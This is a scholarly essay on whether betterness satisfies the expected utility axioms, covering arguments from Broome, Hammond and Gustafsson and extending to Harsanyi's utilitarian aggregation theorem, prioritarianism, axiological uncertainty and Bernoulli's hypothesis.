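Most defenses of the axioms treat them as conditions on rational preference. Many economists would regard that as enough, at least for what is good for one person, because, as Broome observes, they usually assume that a person prefers one thing to another exactly when it is better for her. Without this assumption, we need a further argument that betterness satisfies the axioms. McCarthy recalls David Hume's claim that it is not irrational to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. Even if Hume was right, the destruction of the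 world is not better than a scratched finger. A rational preference can therefore be the reverse of betterness, so what is true of rational preference is not automatically true of betterness.

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome argues that good is *coherent*, meaning that betterness relations satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. He extends the defense of the axioms from rational preferences to betterness itself, because he thinks the most straightforward argument, which identifies betterness with the preferences of some rational person, cannot fully succeed. That argument supposes that someone always prefers the better of two prospects. If her preferences are rational, and rational preferences satisfy the axioms, then so does betterness. But anyone who doubts that betterness satisfies the axioms will also doubt that she is rational by the standard the axioms set.

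McCarthy advises philosophers who have a good argument that rational preferences have a certain structure to rewrite it as an argument about betterness. This is almost always simpler, and assumes less, than keeping the original argument and adding the premise that a rational agent prefers what is better. The rewriting is easy for transitivity, because Broome's argument that every comparative is transitive does not depend on what is being compared. If it works for worlds, it works for prospects too.

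In the direct argument for independence, a biased coin decides which part of each mixture results. If the coin lands on tails, both mixtures give N, so neither is better. If it lands on heads, one gives L and the other gives M. So if L is better than M, the mixture with L is better in one case and no worse in the other. A similar argument persuaded the economist Paul Samuelson to accept independence. Goods that people have together can affect each other's value, as a left shoe is worth more to someone who has the right one. But heads and tails are mutually exclusive, so the outcome on tails is never present to affect the value of the outcome on heads.

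A critic can reply that a prospect's value might depend on how its possible outcomes are related, even though only one of them will occur. For example, it might matter that everyone had a fair chance. One answer is that whatever matters about the other possibilities makes some difference to the world that results. Suppose Ann would be resentful if the agent tossed a coin to decide whether to help her and she lost. A world with a resentful Ann differs from one in which nobody tossed a coin, so a gamble that might lead to the first world is not a gamble on the second. This answer is always available when outcomes are complete worlds.

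But if we can escape any apparent violation by distinguishing more outcomes, the axioms rule nothing out. Broome's solution is to treat two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other, which requires a view about which preferences are rational. Similarly, anyone who applies independence to betterness must decide which differences between worlds can make one better than another, and the axioms don't determine which. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* disputes the conclusion about Humean views of preference that Broome draws from this rule, arguing that standard decision theory assumes that the description of a problem already includes everything relevant to the agent.

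Finer descriptions of outcomes also create strange prospects. If "Ann gets no help after losing a fair coin toss" is an outcome, the ranking must cover a prospect that gives it a probability of 1, even though the outcome includes Ann having had an even chance of something else. We can perhaps compare that world with others, but nobody could choose it as a certainty.

### Hammond's decision trees

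Hammond defends the axioms by a different route, first in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (Hammond 1988) and then, for ethics in particular, in his 1992 essay. He does not assume that there is a ranking. He starts with a *behavior norm*, which specifies the acceptable options in every choice an agent might face. She may have to make several choices in a row, with chance events in between, so he represents her situation as a tree. At some nodes she chooses the next branch, and at others chance does, with known probabilities. Each path ends in a consequence. Hammond imposes three conditions on the norm:

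- *Unrestricted domain*: it covers every logically possible finite tree.
- *Consistency*: at any point in a tree, it recommends the same options as it would if the part still to come were the whole tree.
- *Consequentialism*: if the same prospects are available in two trees, acceptable behavior leads to the same prospects in both.

Independence follows quickly. Suppose that in one tree the weather is fine with probability α, and the agent then chooses between L and M. Otherwise there is a storm and she gets N. In a second tree she chooses at the outset between αL + (1 − α)N and αM + (1 − α)N. Both trees offer the same two prospects, so by consequentialism the norm must allow the same results in each. But once the agent in the first tree knows the weather is fine, consistency requires the norm to allow exactly what it would allow in a simple choice between L and M. So it allows the mixture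 with L in the second tree if and only if it allows L in a choice between L and M.

The conditions also rule out cycles. Suppose that when only two worlds are available, the norm selects Help over Keep, Keep over Neither, and Neither over Help. When all three are available, it must allow at least one, say Keep. But if the agent must first either take Neither or go on to a choice between Keep and Help, she cannot end up with Keep, because she must choose Help if she goes on. This is so although the same three worlds are available. Similar trees rule out allowing Help or Neither.

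These conditions do not yet imply that the agent maximizes expected utility. In Hammond's example with three consequences, the norm ranks prospects by the probability of the best consequence and uses the probability of the second best only to break ties. If Keep is best, Help second best and Neither worst, the norm ranks a one in a million chance of Keep, with Neither otherwise, above Help for certain. To exclude such norms, Hammond adds a continuity condition, under which an option that is acceptable at every probability in a convergent sequence is also acceptable at the limit.

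*Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond 2022) restates the argument in terms of regret over foreseeable mistakes, as opposed to bad luck. It borrows an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to have a radio installed for another $93.85, which seems trifling next to the price of the car. But he realizes he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already had the car. Hammond proves that pairwise comparisons can guide an agent through every finite decision tree without regrettable consequences of this kind if and only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy independence and a related principle of Savage's.

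### Objections to the argument from trees

The agent may have reason to consider the parts of the tree she has left behind. Edward McClennen and Mark Machina have developed theories in which her earlier plans, or the risks she has already run, affect what she should do now. If she resolved in advance to take M in fine weather, because the mixture with M was the best plan overall, she may have reason to take M even though L now looks better. Hammond replies that only the rest of the tree is open to her when she reaches a decision, and that earlier advice alone gives her no reason to act. If keeping a resolution matters morally, it should be counted among the consequences.

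Hammond also counts other considerations, such as rights and who performs an action, as part of the consequences. He admits that this makes consequentialism a tautology, and would prefer people to debate which consequences to include. But the more a consequence can include, the harder it is to accept an unrestricted domain. If "she broke her resolution" can be part of a consequence, the norm must also cover decision trees that end in it even though she never had a chance to make a resolution. Hammond says that a complete ethical theory should handle even entirely hypothetical problems, but some of these trees seem impossible rather than hypothetical.

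Completeness raises a separate worry. A norm always allows at least one option, so Hammond can define one prospect as at least as good as another whenever the norm allows it in a choice between the two. The cautious person who cannot rank Keep against Help would allow both. She also cannot rank Keep against Help⁺, a slightly improved version of Help in which Ben's welfare is 17, so when all three are available she allows Keep and Help⁺ but not Help. Suppose she can take Help⁺ at once or go on to a choice between Keep and Help. If going on is acceptable, she may end up with Help, which she had ruled out. If it is not, she cannot end up with Keep, which she had allowed. Either way, she violates one of Hammond's conditions.

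This may not be much of a fault. She can avoid Help by remembering that she has passed up Help⁺, and nothing ever forces her to take a world worse than another she could have had. Gustafsson (2020) says in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* that arguments that require people to be forced to act against their own preferences do not seem able to establish completeness. In an online discussion of *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, a commenter writes that even if a complete ranking can represent an agent's behavior, it does not follow that she should have complete preferences when she compares her options.

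Gustafsson also shows that defending a stronger version of independence requires more assumptions. A weak version says that if X is preferred to Y, a mixture of Y with Z is not preferred to the same mixture of X with Z. To defend it, he needs just two principles. One is that a rational agent does not follow a plan when she prefers the prospect of another available plan. The other is that rational preferences never force anyone to violate a requirement of rationality.

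But weak independence is not enough for the theorem. Gustafsson proves this with a deliberately implausible theory, in which outcomes are good, neutral or "cancelling". The value of a prospect is the probability of a good outcome minus the probability of a cancelling one, or zero if that would be negative. A good outcome is then better than a neutral one, but a prospect with equal chances of either one and a cancelling outcome has a value of zero. The theory satisfies completeness, transitivity, continuity and weak independence, yet it does not rank prospects by expected utility. To defend a version of independence strong enough for the theorem, Gustafsson must also assume two further principles as well as completeness and transitivity, which are themselves axioms of the theorem.

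His argument does succeed against the economist Maurice Allais's challenge to independence, and it does so without assuming completeness or transitivity. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first pair with an 89 percent chance of $1 million replaced by an 89 percent chance of nothing in each option, so independence does not allow both preferences.

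Suppose a person with these preferences would pay a dollar to get her favorite in each pair, and a fair coin decides which pair she faces. If she pays whichever pair comes up, her chances are 50 percent for $1 million, 5 percent for $5 million and 45 percent for nothing, less a dollar in every case. If she had planned to take the other option in both pairs, she would have had the same chances and kept the dollar.

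The argument does not apply directly to betterness. If betterness had the structure of these preferences, an agent who took the better option at each point would follow a plan with a worse prospect. This is a problem for anyone who thinks she ought to take the better option at each point, but someone who thinks she should follow the best plan instead can accept it.

The same gap affects Hammond's argument. A norm that satisfies his conditions reveals a ranking, but we cannot assume that it ranks worlds by how good they are. Suppose Help is the best world, but the agent ought to keep her promise anyway. A correct norm will then reveal a ranking with Keep above Help. Hammond's conditions therefore support axioms for betterness only if we also assume that agents ought always to bring about the best available prospect.

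### Whose probabilities?

The theorem takes the probabilities in each prospect as given. McCarthy asks where these probabilities come from when we compare prospects morally, and finds difficulties with both main answers.

*Objective* probabilities are part of how the world works. On David Lewis's account, the laws of nature belong to the theory that best combines simplicity, informativeness and fit with what actually happens, and any probabilistic laws among them determine the objective probabilities. This works well for the decay of radium atoms. It is much less clear that there is an objective probability of a run on a particular bank next year, or of a neighbor coming out to help. If there is, the agent may have no way to learn it.

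*Subjective* probabilities are a person's degrees of belief. They are available for any event, but they may be absurd. Someone can have coherent preferences and still think it highly likely that the world will end today. If that belief determined how good prospects are, there would be little point in keeping a promise to help Ann tomorrow. We would have to exclude some beliefs, and McCarthy considers it a major challenge to find a principled way of deciding which ones.

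We must also decide whose beliefs count. Suppose Ben is 90 percent sure that one candidate will win an election, and Cy is 90 percent sure that her opponent will. One policy gives a welfare of 10 to whichever man is right and 0 to the other. A second policy gives each of them 6 whoever wins. Both men favor the first policy, since each has an expected welfare of 9 under it by his own beliefs. But the second is certain to produce a greater total and no inequality. The *ex ante* approach uses each person's own beliefs to determine which policy is better for him, and ranks the first policy higher because both men favor it. The *ex post* approach evaluates the policies using a single probability function that combines the men's beliefs. The second policy has the greater expected total whatever that function is.

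McCarthy treats the choice as an ethical one. Someone who thinks ethics is about coordinating action to achieve good outcomes may want to use objective probabilities and accept that many prospects have no determinate ranking. Someone who thinks of ethics as a fair compromise between people with different beliefs may prefer to follow their unanimous judgments, however irrational their beliefs.

### Deriving the probabilities as well

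Savage's 1954 theorem does not need probabilities as an input. Frank Ramsey had outlined a similar result in the 1920s. Savage begins with a set of *states*, which are ways things might be that the agent cannot affect, and treats an act as a function that assigns an outcome to each state. A suitable ranking of acts lets us derive both a probability for each event and a utility for each outcome. Mongin (2019) notes in *Bayesian Decision Theory and Stochastic Independence* that the subjective probability is unique.

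Savage uses the *sure-thing principle* in place of independence. If two acts have the same outcomes in some states, their ranking depends only on their outcomes in the other states. In Savage's informal illustration, which Fishburn and Wakker give, a businessman would prefer to buy a property if the Republican candidate wins the next election, and also if the Democrat wins. He should therefore buy it, even though he does not know who will win.

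To find probabilities, we compare acts that offer the same two outcomes on different conditions. Suppose an act that gives Help if the road is open and Neither otherwise is better than one that gives Help if a coin lands heads and Neither otherwise. Since the outcomes are the same, the road must be more likely to be open than the coin is to land heads. If the first act is instead exactly as good as one that gives Help if at least one of two fair coins lands heads and Neither otherwise, the probability that the road is open is ¾. Savage assumes that we can divide the states into events as finely as we like, so such comparisons can fix every probability exactly. Each act then amounts to a prospect, and we can find the utilities much as before.

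The method assumes that Help is equally good whichever event it depends on and that any outcome can be paired with any state. Both assumptions cause trouble when outcomes are complete worlds. If the road is closed in a world, no act could bring about that world in a state where the road is open. In his 2022 paper, Hammond avoids this by giving each state its own set of possible outcomes. He instead requires that a single ranking of prospects, covering the outcomes of all states, agree with the ranking in each state. Betterness could supply such a ranking. But Hammond's trees include chance events with known probabilities as well as uncertain states, so he derives only some of the probabilities from the ranking.

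When the ranking is a person's preferences, the probabilities in Savage's theorem are naturally interpreted as her degrees of belief, as shown in the bets she would accept. When the ranking is a betterness relation, there is no person whose beliefs they could be. If the relation satisfies Savage's axioms, the theorem still yields a unique probability function, but we can work it out only if we already know which uncertain acts are better than which. To judge whether trying to reach Ben and Cy is better than going to Ann, we would already need some idea of how likely the road is to be open, and on whose evidence.

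## Does expected utility lead to utilitarianism?

The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms do not specify whose interests count, but Harsanyi (1955) showed in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* that they can still support utilitarianism. He applied the axioms both to what is good for each person and to what is good overall, and linked the two with a Pareto condition. It follows that the overall ranking of prospects maximizes the expected value of a weighted sum of people's utilities.

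Under the full linking condition, *ex ante Pareto*, a prospect that is at least as good as another for everyone is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. "Ex ante" means before anyone knows which world will result. This condition is more demanding than the Pareto conditions in the third section, which compared only worlds that were certain to occur.

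### The aggregation theorem

Suppose that each person's betterness relation, which ranks prospects by how good they are for her, satisfies the four axioms. For each person *i* there is then a function uᵢ whose expected value represents that relation. Suppose that the overall betterness relation satisfies the axioms too, so that the expected value of some function U represents it. The theorem states that if ex ante Pareto holds, there are positive weights a₁, …, aₙ and a constant b such that, for every world w,

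U(w) = a₁u₁(w) + … + aₙuₙ(w) + b.

Harsanyi wrote about preferences. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, follow Broome in restating the result for betterness. The proof has four steps:

1. *Only individual utilities matter.* If two prospects give each person the same expected utility, they are equally good for everyone, and so equally good overall. The overall utility of a prospect is therefore some function F of the list of people's expected utilities.
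2. *F preserves mixtures.* If a fair coin decides between two prospects, each person's expected utility is halfway between what the two prospects give her, and overall utility is halfway too. Biased coins work the same way.
3. *F is affine.* A function that always behaves like this cannot curve in any direction, so it must be a weighted sum plus a constant.
4. *The weights are positive.* If a prospect is better for Ann than another and equally good for everyone else, it is better overall, so Ann's weight is positive.

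The first three steps use only the part of ex ante Pareto that deals with equally good prospects, which is all that Harsanyi assumed in 1955. That part alone allows negative weights. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, notes that U could then be minus the sum of everyone's utilities, so that the world improves whenever someone's life gets worse.

We can illustrate the theorem with the promise case by leaving out Cy and adding a fourth world, Both, in which Ann and Ben both get help. Each person's utility scale runs from 0 to 1.

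| World | Ann's welfare | Ben's welfare | Ann's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Help | 1 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 9 | 16 | 1 | 1 |

Let U be 0 for Neither and 1 for Both. Compare an even chance of Both or Neither with an even chance of Keep or Help. Under each gamble, Ann has an even chance of 9 or 1 and Ben has an even chance of 16 or 4. The gambles are equally good for Ann and equally good for Ben, so they are equally good overall. The first has an expected U of ½, so the second does too, and U(Keep) and U(Help) add up to 1.

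Suppose we judge that Keep is as good as a gamble with a 40 percent chance of Both and a 60 percent chance of Neither. Then Help must be as good as a gamble with a 60 percent chance of Both and a 40 percent chance of Neither. This gives Ann a weight of 0.4 and Ben a weight of 0.6, which we can use to calculate the value of worlds we have never considered. If Ann's utility is ½ in some world and Ben's is ¾, its overall utility is 0.4 · ½ + 0.6 · ¾ = 0.65.

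An egalitarian will object to the comparison of the two gambles. Under the first, either both Ann and Ben get help or neither does, while under the second, it is certain that exactly one of them will. Ex ante Pareto makes this difference irrelevant because each person's prospects are the same under both gambles.

Hänni's proof shows why U must be a weighted sum plus a constant, even if we don't assume free recombination (that any outcome for Ann can be combined with any outcome for Ben). If U had any other form, we could move probability from one group of worlds to another and change the expected value of U without changing anyone's expected utility. (In the table, this means moving probability from Both and Neither to Keep and Help.) According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi's own proof relied on free recombination, which he did not state until 1992. Without it, the weights may not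 be unique. For example, if Ann's and Ben's utilities are the same in every available world, only the sum of their weights matters.

### What equal weights require

The weights of 0.4 and 0.6 depend on how we chose the scales, so Ben's larger weight doesn't mean that U favors him. One unit of utility is a gain in welfare of 8 for Ann and 12 for Ben. If each person's utility rises in proportion to their welfare, a unit of welfare adds 0.05 to U for either of them.

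To guarantee equal treatment we need a further assumption. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use anonymity, which requires that we can compare levels between people, but not gains and losses. Build the weights into the utility functions, and let *w* and *v* be any two welfare levels. Exchanging Ann's and Ben's levels makes no difference, so

u_Ann(w) + u_Ben(v) = u_Ann(v) + u_Ben(w).

Rearranging gives u_Ann(w) − u_Ben(w) = u_Ann(v) − u_Ben(v), so the two functions differ by the same constant at every level. This constant cancels out when we compare worlds with the same people, so we can use one function u for everyone and rank worlds by Σ u(w).

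Anonymity does not determine the shape of u. If u is welfare itself, we get the total rule, and Help is better than Keep in the table by 0.6 to 0.4. If u is the square root of welfare, Ann's gain from 1 to 9 and Ben's gain from 4 to 16 both add 2, so Keep and Help tie. This is why Amartya Sen and John Weymark object that a sum of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities need not be a sum of welfare.

Philosophers also disagree about whether the theorem involves comparisons between people. Broome argued that it presupposes them, while Richard Jeffrey claimed that we can derive them from the theorem's weights. Harsanyi thought that someone who satisfies the premises must act as if she compared people's utilities, even if she lacks the facts to do so. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with him. In the two-person case, we derived the weights from how good Keep was overall, without asking whether Ann's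 gain was larger than Ben's.

### The impartial observer

Harsanyi had published a different argument in 1953, similar to one the economist William Vickrey gave in 1945. Harsanyi imagines a rational and sympathetic observer who has an equal chance of taking anyone's place. One prospect is at least as good as another if and only if she would prefer it or be indifferent between the two. She is rational if her preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. She is sympathetic if, when she assumes that she will have Ann's place, tastes and other traits, she prefers whatever is better for Ann.

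To this observer, a world with three people is a gamble with three equally likely results, so its utility for her is the average of the utilities she assigns to being Ann, being Ben and being Cy. Because she is sympathetic, she ranks Ann's prospects as Ann does, so her utility for being Ann can differ from Ann's own only in its zero and unit. The zeros make no difference to comparisons, so she ranks worlds by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The weights reflect how she compares a gain in Ann's life with a gain in Ben's.

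According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, the 1953 paper did not contain the sympathy condition. Harsanyi mentioned it in a footnote in 1955 and stated it precisely only in 1977. The condition matters in the original promise case, where Keep gives the observer a one-third chance of 9 and a two-thirds chance of 4, while Help gives her a one-third chance of 1 and a two-thirds chance of 16. An observer who maximizes expected welfare chooses Help, but a very cautious one chooses Keep. If each person's own prospects are better when their expected welfare is higher, sympathy rules out the cautious observer, because she would turn down gambles on Ann's behalf that are good for Ann.

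John Rawls later made a similar device famous, but his observer may not use probabilities and must follow maximin, which selects Keep. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider his reason for withholding probabilities spurious. A more basic objection to both versions is that the observer considers only what it would be like to be each person. Someone who thinks the agent owes Ann help simply because the agent promised it therefore has no reason to accept the observer's verdict.

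### Ex ante Pareto against priority for the worse off

Additivity alone does not favor the total rule. Harsanyi also endorsed a 1952 theorem by Marcus Fleming that doesn't involve probabilities. We take a small gain for Ann as the unit, then find a gain for Ben that matters exactly as much, a further gain for Ben that matters as much again, and so on. Separability guarantees that these comparisons don't depend on how Cy is doing. With at least three people and some continuity assumptions, we can measure everyone's position by counting these steps, and the better world is the one with more steps in total. The root-sum rule fits this theorem as well as the total rule does, because the steps need not be equal amounts of welfare.

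The two rules rank some risky prospects differently. Suppose that one prospect is better for Ann than another exactly when its expected welfare for her is higher. An even chance of 0 or 16 is then better for her than 7 for certain, since its expected welfare is 8. But the expected square root is 2 for the gamble and about 2.65 for the certain 7. If only Ann is affected, ranking prospects by the expected sum of square roots puts the certain 7 first, which violates ex ante Pareto because the gamble is better for her and no worse for anyone else.

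It can also happen when everyone has something to gain. Suppose Ann and Ben can either each have a welfare of 7 or toss a fair coin, with the winner getting 16 and the loser 0. The coin toss is better by ex ante Pareto because it gives each of them an expected welfare of 8. But it is worse by the root sum, since (16, 0) and (0, 16) each score 4 and (7, 7) scores 5.29.

Some prioritarians reply that Pareto holds for outcomes but not for prospects (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite Wlodek Rabinowicz, among others). This reply is persuasive in the two-person case. Someone who thinks (7, 7) better than both (16, 0) and (0, 16) knows before the coin lands that the result will be worse than (7, 7), so it would be strange for them to call the toss better. Each person's expected welfare of 8 does not change this, because nobody will end up with a welfare of 8.

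The reply is harder to accept when only Ann is affected. A prioritarian can point out that falling from 7 to 0 would subtract 2.65 on the root scale, while rising from 7 to 16 would add only 1.35. But both the loss and the gain would be Ann's, and we have assumed that the gamble is better for her overall. No worse-off person would benefit if we refused it.

A prioritarian can also give up the assumption about Ann's own good. If her prospects are better when the expected square root of her welfare is higher, 7 for certain is better for her after all, and the root-sum rule satisfies ex ante Pareto. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that the theorem links the right attitude towards inequality with the right attitude towards risk. The total rule corresponds to neutrality about risks to welfare, and priority for the worse off corresponds to caution about them. This response is hard to accept for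 anyone who thinks that priority is a distinctively moral concern, and not just the caution that is good for each person individually.

A third option is to take the square root of each person's *expected* welfare and add the results. The coin toss then scores 2√8, or 5.66, and beats the 5.29 of (7, 7), as ex ante Pareto requires. But the toss scores higher than either of its possible outcomes, which each score 4. This violates independence, which implies that a mixture of two equally good worlds is no better than either. The economist Peter Diamond used a case of this kind to argue against independence.

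Ex ante Pareto has a separate problem when people disagree about probabilities. In the election example from the last section, Ben and Cy both favored the policy with the smaller total because they disagreed about who would win. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that we can accept both the ex ante and the ex post criterion under risk, where everyone uses the same given probabilities, but not under uncertainty, where people's probabilities may differ. This, they say, is essentially how Harsanyi's theorems fail to extend from risk to uncertainty. His conclusion is therefore much less secure for real policies, about which people's beliefs differ.

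### Aggregation without expected utility

The theorem seems to depend on expected utility at both levels. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, show that much of it survives without any of the axioms of completeness, continuity and independence. They start with a single *individual preorder*, which ranks prospects over welfare levels in the same way for everyone. This builds in comparisons between people, since it can rank a prospect for Ann against a prospect for Ben. They then make three assumptions about the overall ranking:

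- *Anteriority*: if every person faces the same prospect in one lottery as in another, the lotteries are equally good. (A lottery here covers everyone's welfare, and a prospect covers one person's.)
- *Reduction to Prospects*: if two lotteries each guarantee that everyone will end up at the same level as everyone else, the better lottery is the one that gives each person the better prospect.
- *Two-Stage Anonymity*: exchanging people's places in a lottery makes no difference to how good it is, even when the lottery is only one part of a mixture.

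These conditions determine the overall ranking completely. For any lottery, we can mix all the versions produced by rearranging people's places, with equal probabilities. By Two-Stage Anonymity, the mixture is as good as the original. Everyone in the mixture faces the same prospect, which is the average of the prospects people had in the original. By Anteriority, the mixture is also as good as a lottery that draws one result from this average prospect and gives it to everyone. Reduction to Prospects then ranks any two lotteries of this last kind by the individual preorder.

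In the promise case, Keep and Help become the same gambles that the impartial observer faced, although this argument involves no observer. Help is better than Keep if and only if its gamble is better for an individual. If we rank individual prospects by expected welfare, we get the total rule. If we rank them first by how small the chance of the lowest welfare level is, we get leximin. If the individual preorder is incomplete, the overall ranking is too.

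More surprisingly, we can get rankings that look egalitarian. Suppose we value a prospect by counting each unit of welfare at the square of the chance of getting at least that much. An even chance of 5 or 0 is then worth 5 · ¼ = 1.25. With four people, this rule ranks (1, 1, 1, 1) above (5, 0, 1, 1), by 1 to 0.81, but ranks (5, 0, 0, 0) above (1, 1, 0, 0), by 0.31 to 0.25. Both comparisons differ only in whether the first two people get (1, 1) or (5, 0), so the ranking violates separability. It comes entirely from an attitude to individual risk, though an observer might think it places value on perfect equality.

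Dropping independence can lead to a conflict with ex ante Pareto. Suppose Ben has 1 for certain, and Ann can have either 1 for certain or an even chance of 5 or 0. By the same rule, the gamble is better for Ann, by 1.25 to 1, and makes no difference to Ben. But the average prospect with the gamble is a ¼ chance of 5, a ½ chance of 1 and a ¼ chance of 0, which is worth 0.81, while the average prospect without it is worth 1. So the gamble is worse overall, contrary to ex ante Pareto. McCarthy and colleagues prove that, given their three assumptions, a strong form of Pareto is essentially equivalent to a strong form of independence. Anyone who rejects expected utility but wants to keep the rest of Harsanyi's approach will therefore have to give up part of Pareto as well.

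What remains utilitarian is an indifference to how welfare and chances are distributed. Consider three lotteries for Ann and Ben:

- (16, 0) for certain;
- an even chance of (16, 0) or (0, 16);
- an even chance of (16, 16) or (0, 0).

In all three, the average prospect is an even chance of 16 or 0, so they are equally good whatever the individual preorder. Someone who values fair chances would rank the second above the first, and someone who values equal results would rank the third above the second. McCarthy and colleagues call every ranking that satisfies their assumptions "generalized utilitarian". The published version of the paper, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), describes them as "utilitarian in flavour". The label is broad, since it covers even maximin as a ranking of worlds. But if the individual preorder satisfies expected utility, the overall ranking must maximize expected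 total utility. This is the conclusion of Harsanyi's theorem with anonymity, reached without assuming that the overall ranking satisfies the expected utility axioms.

For worlds with different numbers of people, McCarthy and colleagues treat nonexistence as if it were one more welfare level. We can then describe Keep as a world of three people, or of four possible people, one of whom, Dee, does not exist. The second description adds a ¼ chance of nonexistence to the average prospect. They assume that adding the same chance of nonexistence to two prospects never changes their order, so that the ranking doesn't depend on which description we use. We can still choose how nonexistence compares with each welfare level, and different choices lead to critical-level rules or versions of the average rule.

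*Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) reaches the more definite conclusion stated in its title. Its new axiom applies only to people who are sure to exist, and only when one prospect *stochastically dominates* another, which means it gives them at least as high a chance of reaching each level of wellbeing and a higher chance of reaching some. The axiom therefore doesn't require deciding whether existing can be better for someone than never existing.

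### Rival axiologies in place of people

The individual rankings in Harsanyi's structure need not belong to people. *Maximising Expected Value Under Axiological Uncertainty* (Riedener 2015) applies the structure to someone who is unsure which axiology is true. In Riedener's example, Red has a pill that can relieve either a person's mild pain or an animal's much greater pain. Red is torn between an axiology that favors humans and one that does not. Even if the first is true, so that helping the person is better, we can still ask which option is better given Red's uncertainty.

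Riedener (2020), in *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty*, proves a theorem about such cases. He assumes that each axiology satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and does not rank everything as equal, and that the ranking in light of uncertainty satisfies the axioms too. His Pareto condition holds that if every axiology with a positive probability ranks one option at least as high as another, and at least one of them ranks it higher, then that option is better in light of the uncertainty. If they all rank the two as equal, they tie. It follows, with one further assumption, that the better option is the one with the greater expected value across axiologies,

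Σ pᵢ · Gᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of axiology *i* and Gᵢ is the option's expected value according to it.

Riedener needs the further assumption because weights alone do not separate the probability of an axiology from how much is at stake if it is true. An unlikely axiology with high stakes can have the same weight as a likely one with low stakes. He separates them by also ranking prospects in which the axiologies have different probabilities, and requiring these rankings to be consistent with one another. Some of these prospects are strange, such as his example of a demon's button that makes an animal suffer if and only if a particular axiology is true. He replies that such a button seems possible, even if nobody will ever face one.

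Suppose the agent in the promise case is unsure whether to rank prospects by expected total welfare or by an axiology that gives promises great but limited weight. The first gives Neither, Keep and Help values of 0, ⅓ and 1, and the second gives them 0, 1 and 0.1. If the distance in value from worst to best is the same on both axiologies, Keep is better once the probability of the second exceeds about 43 percent. If the distance is ten times as large on the second, Keep is better above about 7 percent. The axioms do not determine which of these comparisons is right. But if she judges that Keep and Help tie when the second axiology has a probability of ¼, she implicitly treats the distance as about 2.2 times as large on the second as on the first.

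Riedener regards this as an account of what it means to compare value across axiologies, much as Harsanyi's weights can come from judgments about overall good. It shares the drawback McCarthy raised about the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. An agent who does not know how to rank her options given her uncertainty cannot use the theorem to find out, because the comparisons across axiologies depend on that ranking.

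The theorem does count against some rival approaches. My Favourite Theory, a popular alternative, follows whichever axiology is most probable. This can violate Pareto, because it ignores the other axiologies even when the most probable one ranks two options equally. Letting the others break ties fixes this but violates continuity. Suppose one axiology has a probability of ⅔ and ranks *a* and *b* equally, with *c* below them, while the other ranks *b* and *c* equally, with *a* above them. The revised view ranks *a* above *b* and *b* above *c*. Continuity then requires some mixture of *a* and *c* to be better than *b*, but the more probable axiology ranks every such mixture below *b*, so the revised view does too.

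The theorem does not cover absolute promise-keeping or leximin, since they violate continuity themselves. Hänni adds that it is unclear whether duty-based moral theories correspond to rankings of worlds. If they don't, the theorem cannot take them into account. Riedener also thinks that some plausible axiologies may not be precisely comparable, and his thesis extends the theorem to allow for gaps in the ranking. If all we can say in the promise case is that the distance on the second axiology is between one and ten times that on the first, Help is better when the second axiology's probability is below 7 percent, Keep is better when it is above 43 percent, and the two worlds are unranked in between.

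## Do the theorem's numbers measure how good a world is?

Expected total welfare and the expected sum of square roots both rank Help above Keep and Keep above Neither. By expected total welfare, Keep is as good as a one-third chance of Help and otherwise Neither. By the expected sum of square roots, the chance of Help has to be one-half. If Help has utility 1 and Neither has utility 0, Keep's von Neumann-Morgenstern utility is therefore ⅓ or ½, depending on the measure, so the order of the three worlds doesn't determine it.

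There are two ways to explain a utility of ½ for Keep. A person may think that Keep is halfway between Neither and Help in value, so that moving from Neither to Keep improves the world as much as moving from Keep to Help. Or she may measure value by total welfare, which rises by 8 in the first move and 16 in the second, and so place Keep only a third of the way up. She then ranks Keep equal to a gamble with even chances of Help and Neither because she thinks the risk of Neither makes the gamble worse than its average value. Her ranking of these prospects is the same under both explanations.

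*Bernoulli's hypothesis* allows only explanations of the first sort. Broome gave it this name in *Weighing Goods*, where he discusses one person's good. If g is how good an outcome is for her and u is its von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, the hypothesis is that

u = a · g + b

for some positive a and any b. We can make the same claim about whole worlds by letting g stand for a world's value. The theorem already makes ratios of utility differences meaningful. Bernoulli's hypothesis adds that they are ratios of differences in goodness. Its opponents think that goodness has a scale of its own and that u may be a curved function of it. A curve that gives utilities of 0, ½ and 1 to worlds with values of 0, ⅓ and 1 expresses caution about risk.

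### The case for neutrality about risk

According to Broome, Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 work on gambling showed that someone who maximizes an expected value need not be neutral about risks to her money. For her, $100 for certain can be better than an even chance of $200 or nothing. But Bernoulli seems to have assumed that she is neutral about risks to her good itself, which Broome finds implausible at first sight. Suppose the goodness of a day for someone is the number of hours she spends thinking about deep problems in philosophy. Bernoulli's hypothesis implies that an hour for certain is no better for her than an even chance of two hours or none.

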